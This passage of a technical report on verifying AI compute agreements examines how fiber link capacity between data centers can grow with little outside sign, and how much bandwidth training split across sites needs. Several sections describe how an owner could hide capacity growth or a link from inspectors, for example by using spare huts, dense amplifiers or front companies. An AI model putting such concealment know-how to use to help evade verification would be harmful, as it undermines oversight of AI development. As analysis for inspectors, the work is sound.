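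Both assessments are about buyers who already have modern links and need far more capacity, and some pairs could gain more than they suggest. The newest transponders and the L band could triple the capacity of a pair with 400-gigabit channels in the C band alone, from 25.6 to 76.8 terabits per second. A pair with 100-gigabit channels could carry eight times as much as it does now. The pair from around 2000, with only 8 of its 80 channels lit, could carry 720 times as much if its fiber were good enough for Internet2's equipment.

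An inspector who learns that two sites are connected by one lit fiber pair needs to know how old the equipment is and how many channels are in use before estimating how quickly the link's capacity could grow. A country with many old networks has more of this hidden capacity than one that has just modernized.

For now, though, many operators can't get the equipment. Sales of optical transport equipment were 24 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and some manufacturers were quoting delivery dates in 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*. Dell'Oro says demand far exceeds supply. An operator that ordered early, or that already has transponders with unused capacity, could upgrade in days, while a competitor might wait more than a year.

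### Records on standard fiber

Laboratory records suggest how much more the fiber already in the ground might carry one day. The highest so far is 450 terabits per second, which Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) and five foreign partners reached over ordinary fiber under London. The signal traveled 39 kilometers, from University College London to a data center in Docklands and back.

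NICT's *World Record* (2026) reports a transmission using 42.4 terahertz of spectrum, with 1,273 channels across five bands. Commercial systems use up to about 10 terahertz. The researchers achieved 10.6 bits per second per hertz, a third more than Ciena's newest channels at their standard spacing, so most of the increase in throughput came from using more spectrum. They needed amplifiers containing bismuth and thulium for the three extra bands because the usual erbium amplifiers don't work there.

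This record is more relevant than earlier ones because it used installed fiber, and real cables lose extra light at splices, connectors and old repairs. The team measured each channel, analyzed the received signal afterwards, and calculated that an ideal error-correcting code would allow 450 terabits per second in total. It did not send useful data at that rate. A working system would need more than a thousand transponders at each end, many of them for bands where nobody sells long-distance transponders.

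The previous record used a different method. NICT's *Novel Transmission Technique Enables World Record 430 Tb/s* (2025) describes a test over 10 kilometers of a standard fiber with a slightly wider core, which some operators have already installed between data centers. At short wavelengths, light can travel through this core in three patterns, and the team sent separate data in each. This tripled the capacity of one band, bringing the total to 430 terabits per second with only 30.1 terahertz of spectrum.

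Record throughput falls as distance increases, as Shannon's formula would suggest. The Japanese carrier NTT sent 160 terabits per second over more than 1,000 kilometers of standard fiber in 2025, using a newly opened band beyond the L band, according to Converge Digest's *NTT Breaks 160 Tbps Barrier on 1,000 km Fiber Using X Band* (2025). In March 2026, NTT researchers presented a test that sent just over 100 terabits per second across 2,000 kilometers, using 92 channels in three bands and low-noise amplification, according to OFC's *Researchers send 100 Tb/s of data over 2,000 km* (2026).

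Equipment on sale today can't reach these figures. According to Yang Chao, an engineer at China Information Communication Technologies Group, commercial equipment using the C and L bands can carry at most about 100 terabits per second on standard fiber (Zhou Sitong 周思同, 2026, *我国团队创造世界最大单纤双向实时光传输容量纪录*). This is close to the 97 terabits per second that Shannon's formula gives at 15 decibels. If equipment for all five bands in the London test ever became an ordinary product, the potential capacity of short links would rise more than fourfold without new cable.

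### Hollow and multicore fiber

Some of the largest recent gains came from new kinds of fiber. New equipment at the ends cannot turn an old strand into one of these, because the manufacturer forms a strand's internal structure when drawing it from molten glass. An owner who wants the new fiber has to install new cable, which can go through a spare duct.

Multicore fiber has several light-carrying cores inside one strand. In October 2026, Yang's group and its partners sent 3.2 petabits per second through 10.3 kilometers of fiber with 24 cores. Unlike the London team, they used commercial coherent modules and received the data in real time. Each core averaged 133 terabits per second, only a third more than Yang's ceiling for ordinary fiber, so nearly all of the gain came from having 24 cores instead of one.

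In hollow-core fiber, light travels through air or another gas inside a thin glass structure. It moves almost as fast as in a vacuum, which cuts travel time by about 30 percent. Very little of the light touches glass, so the signal is also less distorted and operators can use stronger lasers. *China just sent 51.3 Tb/s through hollow fiber without boosters* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a Chinese manufacturer sent 51.3 terabits per second over 128 miles of it without amplifiers along the way. Ordinary fiber would normally need an amplifier hut at less than half that distance. TechRadar's *Chinese researchers send world-record bidirectional data transmission over 626 miles* reports that a later Chinese test reached 64 terabits per second over 626 miles.

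CableLabs (2026), a cable industry research organization, describes hollow-core fiber as "in production at hyperscale", meaning that the largest data center companies already use it in their networks.

Multicore fiber could make strand counts less informative. NICT (2025) has tested multicore fibers whose glass is no thicker than an ordinary strand's, including one with four cores that carried 138 terabits per second over 12,345 kilometers. A cable made with four-core strands could be as thin as an ordinary one and have the same strand count printed on its sheath, but contain four times as many paths for light.

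## What each kind of upgrade leaves to be seen from outside

An owner can replace transponders, light dark strands or pull new cable without digging a new trench. On a link of up to about 80 kilometers, replacing transponders or lighting dark strands leaves almost nothing for an outsider to see. On a longer route, every added fiber pair needs an amplifier in each hut along the way, and an owner who adds enough pairs has to build more huts.

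### Short links

Replacing the transponders on a lit pair, or adding more to fill idle channels, changes only the racks inside the two buildings. Lighting more strands also happens indoors if the link is short enough to need no huts. The only outdoor work might be joining two strand ends at a manhole, which would take a technician with a van a few hours.

A very large upgrade is more likely to show up in purchasing records. Suppose an owner lights 120 pairs on a 60-kilometer link, each with 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, or 51.2 terabits per second per pair. Xenos (2026), in *Optimizing Optical Architectures for Cloud and AI Networks*, describes a real link between AI data centers with hundreds of pairs equipped this way. The 120 pairs would carry 6.1 petabits per second and need a module at each end of every channel:

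120 pairs × 64 channels × 2 ends = 15,360 modules

Cisco's Acacia unit, a leading supplier, had shipped just over 40,000 modules that run at 800 gigabits, according to Lightwave's *DCI pushes optical demand to grow 16% in 2026* (2026). A single link would have taken more than a third of them. The owner could attract less attention by using 400-gigabit modules. The link would need twice as many, but Acacia had shipped over 750,000, so the order would be only about 4 percent of the total.

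At 20 watts for each 400-gigabit module, the modules would also draw about 300 kilowatts at each end, or 5 percent of the 6 megawatts used by a site with 5,000 AI chips. Someone reading the site's electricity meter would have trouble telling this extra power from that of a few hundred more chips. If the owner lit 10 pairs instead of 120, the modules would draw less than half a percent of the site's power.

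### Amplifiers for 120 pairs

Network Connex, which builds amplifier huts, says in its question-and-answer page *ILAs* that a hut's needs are "directly proportional" to the number of fibers running on the route. The equipment maker Nokia sells an amplifier that serves one fiber pair in both directions across the C and L bands. It typically uses 160 watts, with a maximum of 180, and takes up two rack units, or about 9 centimeters of rack height.

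Suppose the owner of a 500-kilometer route wants to light 120 pairs, with a hut every 80 kilometers. The route needs six amplifier sites. (For comparison, a 500-mile route under construction between St. Louis and Tulsa will have eight, about 56 miles apart, according to JSA's *LSC Supports AI Innovation With New Dark Fiber Route*.) The amplifiers at each site would use:

120 pairs × 160 watts = 19.2 kilowatts

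They would fill six racks of 40 units each. Cooling and other overheads also use power. Meta (2025), the owner of Facebook, says amplifier sites in North America typically draw 2.5 to 3 times as much power as their equipment uses. Each of the six sites would therefore draw 48 to 58 kilowatts, roughly as much as 40 to 50 American homes. With only one pair lit, each site would draw less than half a kilowatt.

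Many existing huts could not supply this much power. Nokia's *Optical line system evolution for the AI era* describes the typical hut as having room for one 40-unit rack and at most 3 kilowatts of power. Since designers have to allow for each amplifier's maximum of 180 watts, such a hut can serve 16 pairs. Xenos gives the same limit, though in four racks of four pairs each. Unless the owner in the example built larger huts, it would need eight at each site, or 48 along the route. If each site started with one hut, the owner would need 42 more. Network Connex says the smallest amplifier sites cost around $1 million to build.

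People can see these buildings from the road, and Network Connex (2025) describes them as "fenced-in shelters along highways and in rural settings." A compound is usually about 100 feet on each side and may hold several shelters. According to Meta, a traditional site has wall-mounted air conditioners and a backup diesel generator. An outsider with good photographs could use the size of the generator and the number of air conditioners to estimate the most equipment the site could run.

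The power company can learn more than a photograph would show, because it knows how much electricity each site uses and how much its connection can supply. A site that generates its own power would leave no such record. Network Connex expects on-site generation to become more common, perhaps using natural gas or propane. The signs would then be a pipeline connection or regular fuel deliveries.

Growth is much harder to notice up to the limit of 16 pairs. An owner can increase a long route's capacity sixteenfold, from one lit pair to 16, without building anything. Technicians have to visit all six huts, and each site's power draw rises to around 7 kilowatts, so most of the outside evidence is a few parked vans and a higher electricity bill.

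An inspector does not have to examine every hut equally closely. Each fiber pair needs amplification at every site, so the site with the least power and space limits the whole route. Meta says of in-line amplifier (ILA) sites, "If one ILA cannot grow, the entire fiber route is constrained." If one of the six huts on the 500-kilometer route has room for only 16 pairs, the route is limited to 16 even if the other five huts could hold 100, unless the owner can bypass that hut.

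### Adding the L band

Replacing transponders within the same band leaves the huts on a long route unchanged. Adding the L band requires a visit to every hut whose amplifiers handle only the C band, and it uses more electricity. The 2016 C-band amplifier described in Juniper Networks' *Optical Inline Amplifier* typically uses 75 watts, less than half as much as Nokia's amplifier for both bands. Adding the L band to every pair might therefore roughly double the amplifiers' power use while doubling the usable spectrum.

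Some owners have already done this work. Ciena's *RLS*, a product page, describes a system whose amplifiers cover both the C and L bands from the start. The owner can fill the C band first and add the L band years later by changing equipment only at the ends, without visiting the huts. To an outsider, the upgrade looks the same as one on a short link.

This system also makes electricity use a poor guide to lit capacity. It fills the unused parts of both bands with artificial noise, so the amplifiers carry a full load of light from the first day. Ciena explains that real channels replace the noise as the owner adds them. A pair with 5 channels lit should therefore need about as much power in the huts as a pair with 64. A hut's electricity use can help someone estimate how many pairs have working amplifiers, and therefore the equipped capacity, but not how many channels are lit.

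### Crews, reels and compressors

Pulling or blowing new cable is the most noticeable of the three upgrades while the work is going on. On a 60-kilometer route with 2-kilometer runs, crews work at about 30 access points. They bring a compressor, a blowing machine and a truck carrying a cable reel that can weigh a couple of tonnes, and they often close part of a road. Splicing crews then visit some of the same points.

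A crew blowing fiber into a duct may spend only half a day at any one manhole, and it leaves no scar in the ground once it puts the cover back. The work also looks like many other jobs, such as repairing a damaged cable or extending home broadband, so seeing one crew tells an observer little. Similar crews at a series of manholes leading from one data center to another would be much better evidence, but the observer would have to be watching during the right few weeks. Where the work needs permits, they leave a record that lasts longer.

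On the 500-kilometer route, the same method would take 250 runs. At two or three runs a day, one crew would need about four to six months for the blowing alone, and five crews would need about a month. The new cable would add no working capacity until the owner installed amplifiers for it. An observer who missed the crews might still notice the work at the huts.

### Lumen's 176 sites

Lumen's building program shows how much construction an upgrade through old ducts can involve. By September 2025, Lumen had work under way at 176 amplifier sites across the United States (Lumen, 2025). Its new shelters can supply up to three times as much power as traditional ones in the same space. Telecom Ramblings links the extra power to the amount of new fiber that Lumen will have to keep lit.

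At a typical spacing of 50 miles, 176 sites would serve about 8,800 route miles. Lumen added new fiber along only about 2,500 route miles that year, so it was probably preparing many of the sites before the cable arrived, although some may have been for routes it had finished earlier. An outsider watching the amplifier sites could therefore have had advance notice of growth otherwise hidden in the ducts.

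But Lumen wasn't trying to hide the work, and published photographs and a three-part documentary series about it. Its shelters also serve routes shared by many customers, so a new shelter does not reveal which data centers will use the extra capacity. A government that wanted to conceal a link could build the shelters under the name of an ordinary telephone company, on a route where customers plausibly needed more bandwidth.

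Construction may become quicker. At present, builders usually fit out much of the shelter elsewhere, truck it to the site and lift it onto a concrete pad with a crane, according to the Fiber Broadband Association's *Fiber for Breakfast Week 7* (2026). Meta wants a building that arrives in flat panels light enough for two people to carry, needs no crane and little concrete, and is ready, with its racks installed, in three or four days. Someone checking satellite images once a month could miss all the work, but the finished building would appear in the next image.

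New shelters also leave room for growth that can't be seen from outside. Meta's design has 24 racks and requires 2 kilowatts of cooling for each, or 48 kilowatts in all. That is enough for 266 of Nokia's amplifiers at maximum power. If the owner lights 20 pairs in the first year, the building will look the same when it serves 200, although its electricity use would increase tenfold and its air conditioners would have to run much harder. Photographs could help an outsider estimate how many pairs the building could serve, but not how many it serves now.

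### Amplifiers that serve many pairs

In 2026, several equipment makers introduced "multi-rail" amplifier systems, which handle many fiber pairs, or rails, in one rack. Ciena's fits up to 128 pairs in a rack. Nokia's *When AI meets line systems* describes one that fits 160, with four pairs in a single rack unit. Converge Digest reports that the optical component maker Coherent has also put four pairs in one unit. Cisco says its version uses 75 percent less power and 80 percent less rack space per pair. By June, Ciena had its first order, from one of the largest data center companies, according to Fierce Network's *Ciena reports Q2 2026 revenue of $1.57B, up 40% YoY*.

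The manufacturers sell these systems largely as a way to avoid new buildings. In Xenos's example, an AI network carrying 20 petabits per second would need 22 huts with ordinary amplifiers and one with Ciena's new system. The 22 huts seem to be for each amplifier site, not the whole route, because 22 huts with 16 pairs each would hold 352 pairs, which at 57 terabits per second per pair would carry 20 petabits per second. The 500-kilometer route would need 132 huts for that much capacity. Network Connex gives the size of a hut as 24 by 36 feet, so 22 of them would cover 19,000 square feet, nearly twice the area of a typical compound. That expansion would be obvious in satellite images. Xenos called this customer "extreme" in an interview for Fierce Network's *Ciena makes the case for hyper-rail photonics in data center fiber networks*, and said that some versions of the system will fit older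 huts.

These systems therefore make growth harder to notice, though by less than the advertised figures suggest. Ciena advertises a 32-fold increase in density and Nokia a 40-fold one. Both figures make sense if an ordinary rack holds four fiber pairs, but Nokia's existing amplifier takes only two rack units, so 20 would fit in a 40-unit rack. The lower number is probably due to power, since Meta says older sites were designed for 600 to 800 watts per rack, enough for about four of these amplifiers.

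In an old hut with a fixed power supply, saving electricity matters more than saving space. Nokia says its new system cuts the power per amplifier by more than 60 percent, and Ciena and Cisco advertise savings of up to 75 percent. If those savings apply to a 180-watt amplifier, each pair would need 45 to 72 watts, and a 3-kilowatt hut could serve about 40 to 65 pairs instead of 16. That is 2.5 to 4 times as many, well short of 32 or 40 times. A rack with 128 pairs at 45 watts each would use about 5.8 kilowatts, nearly twice what the typical hut can provide.

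Even this smaller gain would be almost invisible. An owner who replaced 16 ordinary amplifiers with a dense system for 65 pairs would use about as much electricity as before, so an observer could not detect the change through the power company or the generator. At 51.2 terabits per second per pair, the hut's potential throughput would rise from 0.8 to 3.3 petabits per second.

Better cooling could extend this further. Ciena says cooling takes up to 70 percent of the power at some sites. Meta's goal is to reduce a site's total draw to less than 1.5 times what the equipment uses, although it had not chosen a cooling system when it described the project. If an owner achieved 1.5 with amplifiers that use 45 watts per pair, all 120 pairs in the 500-kilometer example would draw:

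120 pairs × 45 watts × 1.5 = 8.1 kilowatts per site

An old hut with 16 ordinary amplifiers running at full power would already draw 7 to 9 kilowatts, including cooling. The owner could in principle go from 16 pairs to 120 without a larger building or a higher electricity bill. Technicians would have to replace the cooling equipment at all six sites and provide for more power inside the hut, but a passer-by could easily take this work for ordinary maintenance. This best case combines a manufacturer's highest advertised saving with a cooling target that Meta had not yet met.

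Hollow-core fiber could eventually let owners remove the huts on some routes. The lowest loss achieved so far is 0.04 decibels per kilometer, according to Nokia. At that rate, light would lose 20 decibels over 500 kilometers, the same as over 80 kilometers of ordinary fiber at 0.25 decibels per kilometer. Real cables have splices and lose more light than the best samples, and Network Connex says the fiber is still used only on campuses, not on long routes with amplifiers. Before removing any huts, the owner would have to install new cable, with crews at hundreds of access points.

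### Comparing the upgrades

The times in this table assume the owner already has the equipment and the rights to do the work. Waiting for equipment could add a year or more. A customer buying a wavelength from a carrier may also have to wait longer than the physical work takes. Lumen offers delivery in 20 business days on some routes. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Lumen launches Multi-Cloud Gateway (MCGW) and expands metro fiber network* (2026) describes this as much faster than usual.

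| Upgrade | Capacity multiplied by | Time needed (estimates) | Signs on a short link | Signs on a long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on idle channels | 10, if 8 of 80 were on | Days | None | None |
| Newer transponders in the same band | 1.15 to 1.5 for recent equipment, about 40 for equipment from 2000 | Days | None | None |
| Adding the L band | About 2 | Days on a short link, weeks on a long one | None | Visits to every hut, unless the amplifiers already cover both bands |
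| Lighting dark pairs | 16, if one pair becomes 16 | Days on a short link, weeks on a long one, longer if it needs new huts | None, or a van at a manhole | Visits to every hut and usually more electricity; new or larger huts once the old ones are full |
| Pulling a 1,728-strand cable | 10 pairs could become 874 | Four to six weeks for 60 kilometers, months for 500 | Crews, reels and compressors at about 30 access points | The same at about 250 points, plus the work at huts needed to light the pairs |

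It is therefore mostly true that short links can gain capacity without any outside sign. The capacity of a 60-kilometer link with plenty of dark strands may have grown several hundred times without anyone seeing work on it. On a long route, the absence of new huts or larger power connections is stronger evidence, but only against very large increases. A route with a hut limited to 3 kilowatts of equipment probably carries less than about 3.5 petabits per second. Where the owner has recently built large huts, as Lumen has, the limit is several times higher, and electricity records are more informative than the buildings.

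## How much capacity a training run split between sites needs

A hidden increase in capacity matters to an agreement on AI only if it lets sites do something together that they could not do before. Training one model across several sites can require anywhere from less than one gigabit per second to several petabits per second. The amount depends on the size of the model, how long the chips can wait for data and, most of all, how often the sites exchange results.

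### Exchanging results at every step

An AI model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text or images and calculate how every parameter should change. Engineers call this set of changes the gradient.

The simplest way to divide the work between sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The sites then exchange their gradients, average them and apply the average to every copy, so that the copies are identical again before the next step. The shares need not be equal. Patel and colleagues point out that a campus with 75,000 chips can take a batch three-quarters as large as one with 100,000, so that both finish at the same time.

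No site can start the next step until it has the averaged gradient. Mark Russinovich, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, says that any slow part of the process holds up the entire job while the other chips sit idle. The capacity needed to avoid this is:

capacity = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (time allowed − travel time)

If a model has 2 trillion parameters and the sites send 16 bits for each, the gradient is 32 terabits. Exchanging it between two nearby sites in a quarter of a second takes 128 terabits per second in each direction, or three fiber pairs, each carrying up to 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second. If the exchange can take 5 seconds, it needs only 6.4 terabits per second, which is eight channels on one pair. Distance makes little difference, because light travels 1,000 kilometers through glass in about 5 milliseconds.

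### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in 2025 by the research organization Epoch AI, describes a much larger hypothetical example. A ring of 4,800 kilometers of fiber would join data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with about 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together, the data centers would draw 10 gigawatts and run about 3.7 million chips to train a model with 72 trillion parameters in 100 days.

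The time available for each step depends on the size of the batch. Bigger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size, extra text hardly improves the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments to a limit of about 1.1 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model would train on 2,000 trillion tokens:

2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per step ≈ 1.8 million steps

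100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

Epoch AI rounds this to 5 seconds and wants the exchange to add no more than 5 percent, or 250 milliseconds.

Each of the 23 sites cuts its gradient into 23 pieces. The sites pass the pieces around the ring in both directions, each adding its own contribution, and then pass the finished sums around until every site has them all. Each link carries about one gradient's worth of data each way per step, and adding more sites barely changes that. Traffic would be far higher if every site sent its whole gradient to the other 22.

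72 trillion parameters × 16 bits = 1.15 petabits

1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second = 0.19 seconds

Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, which brings the total to about 220 milliseconds. A 6-petabit link between neighboring sites therefore meets the target with a little to spare. Each exchange would fill the link for about a fifth of a second in every five seconds, so its average use would be only about 4 percent.

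### Checking the fiber

Epoch AI says that each link needs about 120 fiber pairs, with 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second on each, or 51.2 terabits per second per pair. The arithmetic is right:

6,000 terabits per second ÷ 51.2 = 117.2, or 118 whole pairs

The figure of 64 channels is a little high for the C band alone, which has room for 53 at that speed. An operator would need 142 fiber pairs using only the C band, or 71 if it filled both the C and L bands. The links average 209 kilometers, well within the range at which 800-gigabit transponders can run at full speed.

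A link of 120 pairs has 240 strands, which is 28 percent of an 864-strand cable or 14 percent of a 1,728-strand cable. An operator with a new, mostly dark cable between two sites could therefore build the link and still have most of the strands left. Older routes have fewer strands. The link would take more than half of a 432-strand cable from around 2000, and Zayo's network averaged only 134 strands per route mile before its current building program.

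Epoch AI estimates the cost of the whole network at about $410 million, compared with roughly $240 billion for the data centers and their servers. About $256 million of the network's cost is for digging and laying the cable, and an owner with enough dark strands would not have to spend it.

The estimate is probably far too low for the equipment. It allows for network switches but does not list transponders. At 15,360 transponder modules per link, the ring would need about 353,000, almost nine times as many 800-gigabit modules as Acacia had shipped. Epoch AI also expects amplifiers to add less than $5 million, but the ring would have 46 amplifier sites, two on each link, and Network Connex says even the smallest cost around $1 million each to build. Even if correcting both made the network ten times as expensive, it would cost less than 2 percent as much as the data centers and servers, so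 getting enough modules would be harder than paying for them.

### Accepting a slower run

The figure of 6 petabits per second depends heavily on the 5 percent target. This table uses the same model and the same 5 seconds of computing, but with a longer exchange. It assumes that the chips do nothing while they wait.

| Time for each exchange | Longer training time | Capacity needed | Fiber pairs |
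|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 5% | 5.1 petabits per second | 100 |
| 0.5 seconds | 10% | 2.4 petabits per second | 48 |
| 1.5 seconds | 30% | 0.78 petabits per second | 16 |
| 5 seconds | 100% | 0.23 petabits per second | 5 |

A company in a race with its competitors might refuse to wait 30 percent longer. A government could be more patient, and Scher and Thiergart make a similar argument about the extra cost of splitting up a training run. A government that accepted the longer wait would need 16 fiber pairs, which is as many as a single old amplifier hut can serve.

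Sites can also send data while they compute. The gradient for the last layers of a model is ready before the gradient for the first layers, so a site can start sending it early. If the exchange overlapped completely with the 5 seconds of computing, five pairs would be enough and the exchange would add no time to training. In real systems the overlap is partial, and Epoch AI describes its assumption of no overlap as the worst case.

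The fiber needed depends as much on the design of the model as on the network. Only about 4 trillion of the 72 trillion parameters are active for any given token, but the sites have to exchange the gradient for all 72 trillion. A model with 4 trillion parameters, all active for every token, would take about as much computing to train on the same text. Its gradient would be an eighteenth of the size, so six fiber pairs would meet the 5 percent target instead of 100. The number of chips at two sites is therefore a poor guide to how much fiber they need between them.

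### Training across sites in practice

Google has been splitting its training runs for years. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that it had trained Gemini 1 Ultra in several data centers, and Epoch AI says it divided Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings using data parallelism. Patel and colleagues also describe four Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska, three about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. Fifty miles (80 kilometers) is about the longest a link can run without an amplifier hut, so Google could add a lot of capacity between these sites without building anything along the way.

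The most detailed recent account comes from Meta. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has run training jobs on about 100,000 chips in several buildings since it trained Llama 4. Meta uses data parallelism between buildings because it tolerates delay better than other ways of dividing the work, which mostly stay inside a building. Even so, 11.3 percent of all traffic crosses between buildings.

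Meta's links between buildings can carry between an eighth and a third of the data that the chips could send if they all transmitted at once. For a building with 30,000 chips, each with a 400-gigabit connection, that would be 1.5 to 4 petabits per second. Meta's existing short-distance links are therefore probably close to the size that Epoch AI imagined.

Meta now wants to train across regions, which may be more than 200 kilometers apart. Li and colleagues found that data parallelism is not always the best choice for training across regions, particularly for models in which most parameters are inactive at any moment. With pipeline parallelism, an alternative, each site holds different layers of the model and passes its intermediate results to the next site. The traffic then depends mainly on how much text the model processes and how wide its layers are, not on its total number of parameters,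 so the formula above does not apply.

Longer distances have worked in at least one large test. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometers away in Ashburn, Virginia. Together the two sites ran at over 96 percent of the speed of a single site with the same number of chips, despite a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds. Each site combined the gradients from its own chips and sent only the combined version over the long link, in chunks, while other work continued. At 16 bits per parameter the gradient is 5.4 terabits, which one fiber pair at 51.2 terabits per second could carry in about a tenth of a second. The test shows that distance is manageable, but it is much weaker evidence about how much bandwidth the largest models need.

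Microsoft has the most ambitious published plans. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that the company aimed to combine the computing power of several sites for a large training job, though the sites would also do other work. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in the same interview that a site under construction near the one in Atlanta would join a "one petabit network". Carrying one petabit per second would take about 20 fiber pairs at 51.2 terabits per second each. If that is the rate between two sites, they could exchange the gradient of Epoch AI's model in 1.15 seconds, which would lengthen training by 23 percent with no overlap between the exchange and computation.

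Microsoft says it designed the wider network to support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. A gradient for 200 trillion parameters would take more than 3 seconds to send at one petabit per second, so Microsoft presumably expects to exchange gradients while computing continues, send fewer bits, or add capacity. Patel and colleagues had forecast about 5 petabits per second between campuses in one region and 1 petabit per second between regions.

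The Internet2 link between two AI data centers is far smaller, with a capacity of 57.6 terabits per second on one fiber pair. Sending the gradient of a 2-trillion-parameter model over it would take just over half a second, but sending the gradient of Epoch AI's model would take 20 seconds.

Epoch AI expected companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they could find the power, because long links add engineering work and can fail. Microsoft's explanation is consistent with this. It says it is building so far apart because it now has to spread the work across different places to find enough land and power.

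### Exchanging results rarely

All of these figures assume that the sites communicate at every step. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which lets sites communicate less often. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains on its own data for many steps. The sites then combine the total changes in their parameters into a new shared model. If they do this once every 100 steps, they send about a hundredth as much data.

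With the original DiLoCo method, sites still sent a full model's worth of changes in one burst and waited for it to arrive, so the method did not lower peak bandwidth. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while the chips keep computing. It also sends 4 bits per parameter instead of 16.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest version of DiLoCo, which is designed mainly to cope with broken hardware. Sites send their fragments to a central coordinator, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for slow or failed sites. In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments and the sites exchanged one at each step.

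A simulation estimated how much bandwidth eight data centers would need to keep their chips computing 95 percent of the time. For a model with 5 billion parameters and steps of one second, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second. Sending changes to the model in 4-bit form reduced that to 0.84, which is 236 times less than data parallelism needed.

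*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports a test on real links, in which the team trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A single 800-gigabit channel has at least 160 times that capacity. The training ran at about the same speed as in one data center, and over 20 times faster than conventional methods would have on the same connections. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that the last comparison favors the new method, because anyone planning conventional training would have arranged for much more bandwidth.

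### What rare exchanges cost

The saving would matter little if the resulting models were worse. Douillard and colleagues compared Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. At the largest size, the average score on text tests was 68.0 with Decoupled DiLoCo and 67.8 with ordinary training. On image tests, the averages were 55.3 and 56.2. These differences are small enough to be mostly noise.

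There is a limit to how long sites can usefully train alone. The longer they do, the further their copies drift apart, and the average of several very different models may be worse than any of them. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as the method's main drawback and explores better ways to combine the copies. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) instead lets the copies differ slightly all the time. Its approximate exchanges keep the chips busier and tolerate failed connections better, and its results are comparable to DiLoCo's or nearly the same.

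Compression can reduce the capacity needed only to a point before the model's error rises sharply. In experiments by Douillard and colleagues, sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised the error by only 0.09 percent, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32 percent and 1 bit by 83 percent.

In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over a 1,000-kilometer optical link. Sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 let each wavelength carry three times as many updates. The link could also be down for 2 percent of the exchanges with little harm to training, whereas telecom engineers usually aim for 99.999 percent availability. These results come from a network with only 22,000 parameters. A language model with 70 million parameters seemed to tolerate a single bit per value early in training, but Douillard and colleagues' result suggests that this tolerance may not last.

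What nobody has published is a comparison at the scale of the largest models. Epoch AI's imaginary model has 8,000 times as many parameters as the largest one in Google's comparison. If the method did work at that size, the sites would exchange a twenty-fourth of the model at each step, with 4 bits per parameter:

72 trillion parameters ÷ 24 × 4 bits = 12 terabits per step

12 terabits ÷ 5 seconds = 2.4 terabits per second

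Three 800-gigabit channels could carry this traffic on average, compared with the 7,500 that a 6-petabit link would need. Exchanging data less often cuts the capacity needed by a factor of 24, compression by a factor of 4, and spreading the data over the whole step by the remaining factor of 26.

Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, expects methods for splitting training between sites to supplement the largest clusters rather than replace them, because the most demanding training still needs chips with very fast connections. This forecast is reasonable for companies that can choose how to train, but less relevant to someone with a reason to keep sites small. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that large-scale training can run over ordinary internet connections, so limits on bandwidth alone would not prevent it.

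### Which training depends on the fiber

The number of usable strands matters most when sites train a very large model and exchange the full gradient at every step. With one pair at 51.2 terabits per second, Epoch AI's sites would spend more than 22 seconds on each exchange after 5 seconds of computing, and a 100-day run would stretch to about a year and a half. With 120 pairs, it would take 105 days or less. If a cable has one lit pair and 119 dark ones, its potential capacity is therefore a better guide than its lit capacity to what the sites could soon do. On a link without amplifier huts, an owner with the modules in stock could light the dark pairs in days or weeks. On the longer links in Epoch AI's ring, each hut site would need roughly 50 kilowatts, which an outsider would have a fair chance of noticing.

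Spare strands matter much less for a model with 2 trillion parameters, the size of the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew of in 2025. Three fiber pairs could handle the exchange in a quarter of a second, and one pair would be enough if the sites kept computing during the exchange. Most cables between large data centers, even old ones, have that many strands. The useful facts about such a link are whether it exists and what equipment is on its ends.

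Some kinds of training hardly depend on the fiber, whichever method the developer uses. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Developers also use models to write synthetic data, which is text for training other models. Both involve generating huge amounts of text, which many sites can do separately. At about 17 bits per token, 1.1 billion tokens come to 19 gigabits, around a sixty-thousandth of the size of the gradient in Epoch AI's design. The sites need a fresh copy of the model from time to time, but they can keep using the old one while it arrives. Epoch AI expects that much of the computing in a real 10-gigawatt cluster would go to such work. It chose pure pretraining for its design, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, because that is the hardest case for the network.

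Training runs whose sites rarely exchange data need the least fiber capacity. At the rates in Google's experiments, one lit wavelength would be more than enough, as would a share of a connection that a data center already has for other purposes. Counting dark strands or watching huts and manholes would therefore not help an inspector rule out such training. How much future training will work this way depends on whether the results at 9 billion parameters hold for models hundreds or thousands of times larger.

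## What a limit on links between sites could count

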